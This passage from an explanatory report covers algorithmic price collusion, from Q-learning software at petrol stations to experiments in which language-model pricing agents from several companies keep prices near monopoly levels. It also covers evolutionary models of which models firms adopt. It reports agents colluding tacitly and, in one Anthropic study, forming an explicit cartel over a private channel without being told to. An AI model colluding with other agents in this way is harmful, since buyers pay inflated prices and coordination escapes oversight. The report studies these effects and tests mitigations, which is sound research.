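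These comparisons help rule out some explanations, such as that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. If so, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor and at stations whose competitors had not adopted it. The pattern suggests that the software changed how the stations competed with each other.

Converting the petrol stations' 28% increase in margins into a collusion index would require their competitive and monopoly margins. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a margin 28% above the competitive one would give an index of about 0.45. But the stations' prices may already have been above the competitive level before they adopted the software.

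The increase was gradual, taking a couple of years according to Frick, who notes that prices changed about once an hour on average. Two years of hourly changes is about 17,500 rounds, roughly a third of what Frick's programs needed and less than a twentieth of what Calvano and colleagues' fastest programs needed. If the stations' software learned to collude from scratch, it learned faster than both sets of programs. Alternatively, it might have started from a trained strategy or pooled data from many stations.

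But the delay does not show that the software was learning. Frick points out that in a study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, people setting petrol prices took a similar time to learn to coordinate. Managers at the German stations could have gradually adjusted the software's settings as they saw how rivals responded. The higher margins after both stations adopted the software are also consistent with learned punishment, spontaneous coupling or a shared supplier.

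To tell these mechanisms apart, an investigator would need more than margins: the code, or at least records of how each station's software responded to its rival's prices. A difference in how fast sellers can change prices looks less likely as an explanation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's finding that such a difference raises prices for all sellers. If that had been the main cause, margins should also have risen where only one station adopted the software.

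### Assumptions and likely errors

| Assumption in the equations | What real markets do instead | Direction of the error, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues until the long-run outcome appears | Sellers replace products and software, and exploration costs money | Overstates whichever outcome takes longer to reach, whether collusion or competition |
| Programs keep a separate estimate for each price | Some programs use neural networks that generalise between prices | Overstates the time needed for collusion; the effect on the final price is unclear |
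| Rivals learn together | Firms may train programs separately and then deploy them | Overstates collusion, unless the programs share a strategy or have time to relearn (Eschenbaum and colleagues) |
| The learning rule and its settings are fixed | Each seller can choose software that suits its own profit | Probably overstates collusion; independent choices led to prices slightly above competition (Carissimo and colleagues) |
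| The program sets every price | Managers can reject or override it | Overstated collusion in the one experiment described here (Normann and colleagues) |
| Sellers reprice at the same moment | Retailers reprice at different times and speeds | Overstates collusion between Q-learners, less so if they can react to the rival's current price (Conjeaud and colleagues); unequal speeds can push prices up |
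| Sellers have the same costs and patience | Both usually differ | Probably overstates collusion |
| Demand is stable | Demand varies and sellers have to estimate it | Unknown in general; noisy prices can keep competition stable in Possnig's model |
| Prices would otherwise be competitive | Human managers may already charge more | Overstates the harm that the software adds |

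## What happens when language models set prices

A Q-learner learns only from its own profits, whereas a large language model, a program trained to predict text, has already learned from a great deal of writing about pricing, competition and price wars. A seller can have one set prices by giving it a few sentences of instructions, called a prompt.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent's prompt contained its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt did not include the demand curve or the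 fact that the rival was a program.

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so each agent also wrote notes on its plans and insights, which it read in the next round. When a single GPT-4 agent priced as a monopolist, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. They used two wordings of the prompt and ran each 21 times. The profit wording added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

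Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and profits corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit wording on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index was 0.43. Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would score about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs, sellers or rounds. GPT-5.2 still set prices well above the competitive level, but it captured less of the available profit than GPT-4 had with the same wording.

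### How much the wording matters

The undercutting wording does not seem to have given GPT-4 any new information. When the researchers asked whether pricing below the competitor would increase sales, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. They also tried a version of the undercutting wording stating that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should collude less, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685.

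In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap between the two wordings reappeared, but prices were lower. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level. GPT-4's prices had stayed well above that level with the same instructions, so a wording that is safe for one model may not be for another.

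Garra then tested three ways of lowering prices, with seven runs for each wording:

| Change | Average price, profit wording | Average price, undercutting wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| A penalty for prices above the competitive level | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller that picks random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

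The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw only that their profits were lower, and their notes contain no clear sign that they recognised a regulator. Adding a third seller had the largest effect. Part of this effect is ordinary competition, since a third seller also lowers the competitive price, but the agents ended up pricing below even the new competitive price. With seven runs per cell, the ranking of the three measures is more reliable than the exact prices.

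### When the two sellers differ

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same model, prompt and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied these one at a time, mostly with a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. Each setting had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones 0.

The study measures every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Two patient sellers priced 22% above that level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them was impatient and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. The competitive price is lower with more than two sellers, so the table uses the right benchmark for each market. It also uses an approximate collusion index that assumes every seller charged the average price.

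| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Approximate index | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.91 | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 141 |
| One without the rival's price history | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.36 | 151 |
| One larger and one smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 0.87 | 458 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 208 |
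| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51* | 1.31 | 0.36 | Not within 1,000 |
| One patient, one trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 1.47 | 0.12 | Not within 1,000 |
| One patient, one trained Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 1.47 | 0.38 | Not within 1,000 |

*Lowest price in the final round, so the index is only a rough guide.

Differences in patience and information reduced collusion substantially, while a difference in model size only delayed it. With three sellers, prices reached exactly the monopoly level for that market. The study concludes that sustained collusion fails with five sellers, because their prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. But at round 1,000 their price was still about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers.

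The study attributes the low prices against Q-learners to a mismatch between the two types of program, in which the Q-learner can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. That may be right, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found that trained Q-learners also stop colluding when they meet unfamiliar Q-learners. The study's experiment can't separate the effect of a different algorithm from that of a new partner.

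It is also unclear how long the high prices would last. The researchers ended a run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so they would not have seen a later collapse.

Results from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per setting, were more complicated. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, so far above the monopoly price that the index was only about 0.14. Making one of them impatient lowered the average price to 2.00 and raised the index to about 0.96, and the sellers made much more profit.

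An instruction to avoid collusion brought the price for two patient GPT-5-mini agents down to 1.04, just above cost. This effect was stronger than that of Garra's warning, but the price isn't what normal competition would produce, because one seller could more than triple its profit if it alone raised its price to 1.30. Two impatient GPT-5-mini agents priced almost as low without the instruction, so this model's prices seem to swing between extremes.

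### Four sellers and four companies' models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* provides the most recent evidence on named models. It used the cheapest model that each of four companies offered in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Four sellers competed in a version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents received a shortened form of the profit wording and saw the last 20 rounds. Each of the 11 market compositions had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

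| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
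| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index can be low even when prices are high. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost most of their customers, and buyers were worse off than they would have been with a cartel.

Opening prices had a lasting effect. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. Prices then fell, and in markets without GPT they usually stopped changing within about 30 rounds. Markets with Gemini sellers started higher and tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the all-Gemini markets, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Only one of the Gemini–Claude markets ended up overpriced, which helps explain why that combination had the highest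 index but a lower average price than four Gemini sellers.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only individual effect still significant is the low index in the market with one seller of each kind, and it is significant on only one of two tests.

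The sellers that kept prices high did not gain the most. In markets with two models, DeepSeek sellers earned more than their Claude rivals, Claude sellers more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, for example, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Economists call this pattern price leadership, where one firm holds up the price and the others sell more by staying just below it.

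### Do the agents avoid price wars or punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues searched GPT-4's notes for an explanation of the high prices. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit wording.

To see whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its next price. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, and the content of the notes evidently influences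 prices.

The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the profit wording, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next round, and the response then faded. If both charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, it gains about 9% of a normal round's profit and loses about 3% in total from a response of that size. On these figures undercutting would be profitable, although the agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than to the small price changes that dominate this average.

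Fish and colleagues found that agents responded more strongly under the profit wording, which also had the higher prices. In Garra's runs, agents with the undercutting wording responded more strongly. Retaliation therefore does not consistently explain the difference in prices between the wordings.

Punishment also poorly explains the high prices in the four-model experiment. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. Yet a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while three rivals charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. This looks more like naive collusion, in which prices stay high because no seller fully exploits them. How often a model mentioned price wars was also a poor guide to how much it colluded. Such mentions appeared in 53%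 of DeepSeek's notes and only 4% of Claude's, although Claude's markets were far more collusive.

### What the agent sees

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed how a seller connects the model to the market. In their main setting the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. They compared two set-ups:

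- A round-by-round agent sees the full history, including its rival's prices, and names one price each round, much as in the GPT-4 experiment.
- A periodic agent sees a summary of its own results. Every 25 rounds it assigns a probability to each price on a list, and a program draws prices from that distribution until the next update. This needs far fewer calls to the model.

Two round-by-round agents kept prices high even in this market. Two periodic agents moved quickly to the lowest prices on the list.

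To find which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed each feature separately in the market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. Each version had only five runs and results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But their direction agrees with the earlier experiment in which one agent could not see its rival's prices. Possnig also found that outcomes depend on what programs observe, in a quite different kind of learner.

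The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents had full histories and could see their rival's prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, for instance by considering how to avoid a price war. When they had summaries instead and could not see the rival's prices, they did so in at most 6%.

Bichler and colleagues imitated the periodic agent with a short rule that mostly keeps the previous probabilities, favours prices that have recently earned money, and rarely tries prices above its current favourite. It matched the agent's final prices more closely than any alternative they tested. The rule does not explain the round-by-round agent, which sometimes passed up a profitable price cut on the grounds that its rival would respond.

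### Agents that can exchange messages

In all these experiments, the sellers could communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was an explicit cartel rather than tacit collusion, although nobody had told the agents to form one.

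Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but it doesn't report how high the prices were or which models it used. Competitors with identical costs may also charge the same price, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion.

Anthropic's observation that copies of one model tend to make the same choice, even among many options, is more useful for forecasting. In one programming exercise, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. This similarity can help sellers settle on a common price, as when every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, but it can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment.

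### How this differs from Q-learning

When prices in the four-model markets settled, they usually did so within about 30 rounds, or little more than a day if prices change hourly. The fastest Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed about 400,000 rounds, or 46 years at the same rate. Slow learning is no longer a reason to expect competition, and a forecaster has to pay more attention to where the agents start and less to the very long run.

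Fast adaptation also gives sellers a reason to switch to language models. In Bichler and colleagues' market, the periodic agent earned 71–72% of all profits over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. A seller can therefore profit from a language model without collusion.

A sentence in the prompt can matter as much to a language model's pricing as the learning rate or discount factor does to a Q-learner's, and its effect is harder to predict. Including a discount factor of zero in the prompt made DeepSeek-based agents price competitively, but including a general preference for earlier profits had no visible effect on GPT-4.

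Language models adjust to a new rival within a run, unlike Q-learners that have stopped learning, but the result still depends on which rival they face. In single runs, Bichler and colleagues' round-by-round agent followed a rival that used a simple rule up to the highest allowed price within 21 rounds, but earned only 29% of profits against an algorithm that used the agent's prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned.

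Results for pairs of models don't predict the result for all four together. The six markets with two models have an average index of 0.36, while the market with all four has an index of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.28. An empirical payoff table that covers only two models at a time could therefore substantially overestimate collusion in a more varied market.

**Dependence on the model version.** Most of these numbers come from models that their makers have since replaced, including GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The four-model experiment is more recent, from September 2026, but it used the companies' cheapest models, with little or no reasoning. Several generations of models have set high prices, so the general risk is fairly well established. Price levels and the ranking of different companies' models would need to be measured again for each release.

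## Building and testing an evolutionary model of language-model agents

The equations for Q-learning come from a rule that specifies how each profit changes each value estimate. Nobody has such a rule for a language model that sets prices. The model starts with strategies learned in training. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output, usually stay the same while a seller uses it, so it adapts only because each new prompt includes an updated history and the agent's own notes.

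An evolutionary model can still be useful, but the forecaster first has to decide what is being selected.

### Where selection can act

Selection could act on an agent's choices within one conversation if prices that earned more became more likely in later rounds. The replicator equation would describe this if the agent shifted probability towards each price in proportion to how far that price's profit exceeded the average. A researcher could test this by giving the agent the same history many times with one profit figure changed, and measuring how its choices respond. Bichler and colleagues' periodic agent may come close to this behaviour, since a short rule that favours recently profitable prices imitated it well. Their round-by-round agent doesn't, because it sometimes passed up a profitable price cut.

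Selection could also act on prompts or weights between conversations. A software supplier might run many versions of a prompt, copy the profitable ones and drop the rest. A replicator equation fits this process if each version's share grows in proportion to its profit advantage and new versions are rare. It doesn't fit if an optimiser uses the records to rewrite the prompt, because one revision can introduce a strategy that no earlier version contained. Retraining the weights on profits is closer to Cross learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. But the same weights govern every situation, so training in one market can change behaviour in another.

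Finally, firms choose which model to use. The imitation interpretation of the replicator equation applies almost literally to this choice, with firms as the agents and models as the strategies. The equation is justified if firms can see what others earn, switch at a rate proportional to the difference in earnings, and meet rivals drawn at random from a large population, and if each model behaves the same way between switches. Real firms also consider subscription costs and existing contracts, and vendors often replace their models, so the equation is at best an approximation.

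### From a payoff table to a forecast

For firms' choice of models, the forecaster can replace the missing learning rule with an empirical payoff table:

1. Run markets with every combination of models and record the average profit of each.
2. Put these profits into the replicator equation and follow it from realistic starting shares.
3. Find the models that survive, and check whether any other measured model could invade.
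4. Redraw the table many times within its measurement error and count how often the answer changes.

The following numbers are invented. Two sellers compete in each market, and each uses model A or model B.

| Seller's monthly profit in thousands of dollars (invented) | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses A | 10 | 5 |
| Seller uses B | 9 | 6 |

If a share $x$ of firms uses A, its average advantage over B is $(10-9)x - (6-5)(1-x) = 2x - 1$, and the replicator equation is $\dot x = x(1-x)(2x-1)$. A takes over if it starts above 50%, and B takes over if A starts below. If two A sellers keep prices high and two B sellers don't, the price buyers eventually pay depends on which model more firms used at the start.

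Suppose each number in the table has a standard error of 0.5, as it would with 20 runs per combination and a standard deviation in profits of about 2.2 between runs. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, at least one of the two stable outcomes disappears in about 15% of redrawn tables. In about 19%, A spreads from a starting share of 25%, although it dies out under the original table. With 80 runs per combination, these figures fall to about 0.5% and 4%.

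The result also depends on which other firms each firm compares itself with. In a market with one seller of each kind, the B seller earns 9 and the A seller earns 5. A firm that compares itself only with its own rival would therefore always switch from A to B, even if 90% of all firms used A and A was more profitable overall.

The four-company experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* has the same feature. DeepSeek sellers priced slightly lower than the Gemini sellers they competed with and earned more. If the Gemini sellers copied these rivals, all four sellers would end up using DeepSeek, and the collusion index in all-DeepSeek markets was only 0.24. Each switch would look sensible to the firm making it, but the four sellers together would earn less than before.

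That experiment lacks the data needed to calculate whether firms that compare themselves with the whole industry would also switch. A replicator equation for four-seller markets also requires the profits when three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another, and the experiment included no such markets.

### Studies that run the dynamics

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives a compact example of the whole method. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code before choosing its moves. The researchers had one model, Kimi K2, write the programs under three instructions: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so with deception where useful. Each pairing had ten runs, and in each run the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds.

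The payoff tables led to different outcomes in two games. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other player takes their coins, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program.

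A larger benchmark, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matched six models in every combination in four games where individual and joint interests conflict, then ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps from equal shares of each model. The models played the games both without any aid to cooperation and with several. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, and under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

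| Setting | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no aid | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues welcome the increase because cooperation benefits all the players. Among competing sellers, though, it would hurt buyers. Sellers who meet every day are in a repeated game, and if the result carried over, firms that switched to more profitable models would end up colluding more. However, the games tested are not pricing games. Each match-up also had only three repeats, so many entries in the payoff tables are uncertain. The broad difference between the single game and the repeated one is more reliable than the identity of the winning model.

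In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied how firms choose software for a repeated pricing game. Each type of software combined a starting policy, learned beforehand, with a rule for adapting it to a new rival. They sampled many payoff tables and looked for Nash equilibria in the firms' choice of software. When both firms had the same costs, every kind of software they tested, including language models, had at least one collusive equilibrium. But an equilibrium is only a possible outcome, and they did not calculate how likely firms are to reach it. When costs were unequal, sensible choices of software greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners.

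Two more studies cover written strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each kind. He measured the payoffs and then ran a Moran process, in which agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and each new copy replaces another agent. He ran the process 500 times for each condition, starting each run with 12 agents and continuing until all were of one kind.

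When runs started with four agents of each kind, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive strategies won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the results were much closer to chance. If eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, aggressive strategies then won 52–77% of runs, compared with 67% by chance.

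These results also show how much a small population can change a forecast. With the most direct prompt, aggressive strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini earned 1.02 per round against each other and 1.08 against cooperative ones. Cooperative strategies earned 1.07 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. Cooperation earns more against either type, so the replicator equation predicts that aggression will disappear from any starting mix that includes cooperators. Yet aggression won 22% of the runs that began with eight aggressive agents. With only 12 agents, a few unlucky replacements can eliminate the more profitable type.

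Even the conversion of strategies into code can affect the result. In that study, a model from each company converted that company's strategies, so differences between companies could partly reflect programming ability. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies from four Chinese models. Cooperative strategies won most often in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 with a different converter. Cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically towards each other, so tiny changes can decide which of them comes first. The share of runs won by aggressive strategies is a better measure. It ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a statistically significant difference.

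### Do the models respond to payoffs as the equations assume?

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. In the replicator equation, the population still follows the same path to the same endpoint, and only its speed changes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used this property to test five models in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each model played against itself in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

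All five models changed their behaviour. Grok 4.20 changed most. Its cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions.

Payoff size does matter in a different evolutionary model, Fermi imitation. An agent copies another with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where Δ is how much more the other earns and β sets how strongly agents respond to that difference. If Δ is 4 and β is 0.1, the probability of copying is 60%. Multiplying all payoffs by 0.01 lowers it to 50.1%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 98%. Copying is therefore almost random when payoffs are small, while the more successful strategy nearly always spreads when they are large.

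Han and colleagues applied this model to four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. As payoffs grew, defectors took over almost completely. The language models, taken together, defected less as payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok. At payoff factors of 0.25 and above, 26–31% of their games looked most like constant defection, compared with 45–100% in the evolutionary model. Defection increased with payoff size in all 80 versions of the evolutionary model that the researchers tested.

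Han and colleagues call this gap descriptive, which seems right, because their evolutionary model describes agents copying more successful strategies, and the agents in the experiment couldn't copy strategies. The result therefore doesn't refute a model of firms choosing software, but it does show that an evolutionary model can't represent how a fixed language model behaves when payoffs change. It also means that a payoff table measured in one unit may be wrong in another, because a language model might play differently when profits are in cents instead of dollars.

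In the same experiment, when no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told "You are selfish" than if told "You are cooperative". Qwen3 and Grok did so at every payoff size. A researcher who uses instructions to define "cooperative" and "selfish" agents needs to measure how they behave before relying on the labels.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied risk instead of payoff size. Six players have 40 units each and play ten rounds, choosing every time whether to contribute nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common fund. Unless the fund reaches 120 by the end, there is a known probability that all the players lose whatever they have kept. The group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half, and exactly 120 in total (an average of 20 each) when it is above.

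Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which only reduced their own payoff. In separate questions, three models mostly identified the better strategy at each risk level, but their contributions hardly changed, so misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain their behavior. When told that only their own payoff mattered, two of the models that had contributed at zero risk nearly stopped doing so, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed much more at high risk than at low risk.

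This is strong evidence against using the replicator equation to describe choices within a conversation, at least in this game. If payoffs drove those choices, contributions should have depended on the risk. But the result makes the equation more plausible for describing how firms choose models. The equation assumes fixed types, and a model that behaves in much the same way whatever the incentives is close to one. The models did respond to the other players, so a payoff table has to include mixed groups.

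Huynh and colleagues tested groups that mixed two models, covering every pair of models in every split from 1:5 to 5:1, and applied Fermi imitation to the payoffs. Within a group, the model that contributes less earns more, because all members face the same risk of loss. If the whole population is a single group of six, selection therefore favours the lowest contributor, Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, groups produced by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a randomly chosen model.

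In a population of 30, with groups formed at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won at moderate and high risk. Its agents almost always contributed exactly their share and earned well when grouped together. The winner changed when the population reached seven or eight. These results held when the researchers resampled the data, but not when they weakened selection or removed one of the candidate models. A forecast about firms could therefore change when a vendor withdraws a model, even one that few firms use.

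### Optimising a prompt for profit

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 sellers share a set of strategic instructions, which started empty. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the records and revised the instructions to raise the sellers' combined profit. The revised instructions could not include specific prices or secret signals. Training used four markets of 30 periods each and three rounds of revision.

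Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. By the third round, the instructions recommended keeping a stable discount to the rival's price, avoiding equal prices and returning quickly to the best confirmed price range after a bad result. The steadier pricing carried over to four new markets. The statistical evidence is modest, as the change in distance from monopoly profit between the original and final instructions had a p-value of 0.03.

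Prompts did not compete with each other in this experiment. Both sellers always used the same instructions, and the optimiser's goal was their combined profit, so an instruction that helped one seller at the other's expense had no advantage. The setup resembles a supplier that serves every seller in a market and improves its product for their joint benefit. If each seller had its own optimiser, an instruction to undercut might spread.

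A study by Luis Celiktemel and co-authors, which Huynh and colleagues summarise, similarly found that cooperation collapsed when prompts evolved through selection between individuals but survived under selection between groups. Among sellers, group selection would mean keeping the prompts used in the most profitable markets, which favours high prices. Whether prompt revision leads to collusion may therefore depend on whether prompts are selected for the individual seller's profit or the whole market's.

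### Modelling the reasoning itself

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, take a different approach. They describe what an agent built on Google's Gemini Pro seems to be maximising, and how that changes from round to round. For two agents, the formula is

$$V_1 = \pi_1 + \theta\,\pi_2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two agents' payoffs, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their actions. θ is the weight the first agent's objective gives to the other's payoff, and γ sets the penalty for a difference between their actions. When θ and γ are both zero, the first agent maximises only its own payoff.

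In one game, two agents act as firms that choose how much to produce, and each earns 15 minus total output on every unit. The competitive output is 5 each, and the output that maximises joint profit is 3.75 each. Both agents started at 5. In the next round the first agent cut its output to 4, which implies θ = 0.4. The other cut its output a round later, and by round 5 both produced 3.75, which implies θ = 1.

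The researchers then forced the second agent to raise its output to 5.625. The first agent responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most. When they forced the second agent down to 2.5, the first went back to 3.75. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. A formula with changing weights can represent this pattern more naturally than a replicator equation.

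Yao and colleagues also propose equations for how the weights change, in which the weight on the other agent's payoff falls as the end of the game approaches and falls sharply after the other agent produces too much. They derived the equations from the agents' written reasoning and from the same experiments they are meant to explain, so the match is not an independent test. The numbers also don't match closely. In a ten-round game, the equation limits θ to 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the values inferred from the agents' actions are 1.0 and 0.6.

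In the resource-allocation game, the prompt that produced cooperation explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised agents to signal, match and punish. With a plainer instruction to maximise total profit over many rounds, agents changed their actions only slowly. The formula may therefore describe how agents follow advice to cooperate rather than how they would discover cooperation themselves.

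### Which results are forecasts

A forecast must specify an outcome before anyone observes it. By that standard, the reasoning model and a replicator equation fitted to choices within a conversation are both descriptions. Tian's test on new markets comes closer to a forecast, but it concerns what a particular optimised prompt will do and uses no evolutionary equation.

The selection results forecast which model would spread if firms imitated each other in the assumed way. None of these studies observed firms switching models. The forecasts deserve most confidence when one model earns more against every opponent and firms compare themselves with the whole industry, because the starting shares then don't matter in a large population. They deserve much less confidence when the winner depends on the starting mix, the population size or which models are included.

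Researchers could test such a forecast fairly cheaply in a laboratory. Normann and colleagues let people choose between setting prices themselves and using one trained program. In a similar experiment, researchers could measure the payoff table for several language models in advance, offer those models to participants, and record which ones they adopt after seeing everyone's profits.

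## Forecasting conventions in groups of language-model agents

A seller that keeps its price high could profit by undercutting its rivals, but in many unwanted conventions an agent has nothing to gain by deviating alone. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. An agent that switched alone might only make its code harder to combine with the rest.

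Several patterns of behavior can be stable when no agent gains by deviating from them. The forecaster then has to predict whether a group will settle on one, and which one.

### The naming game

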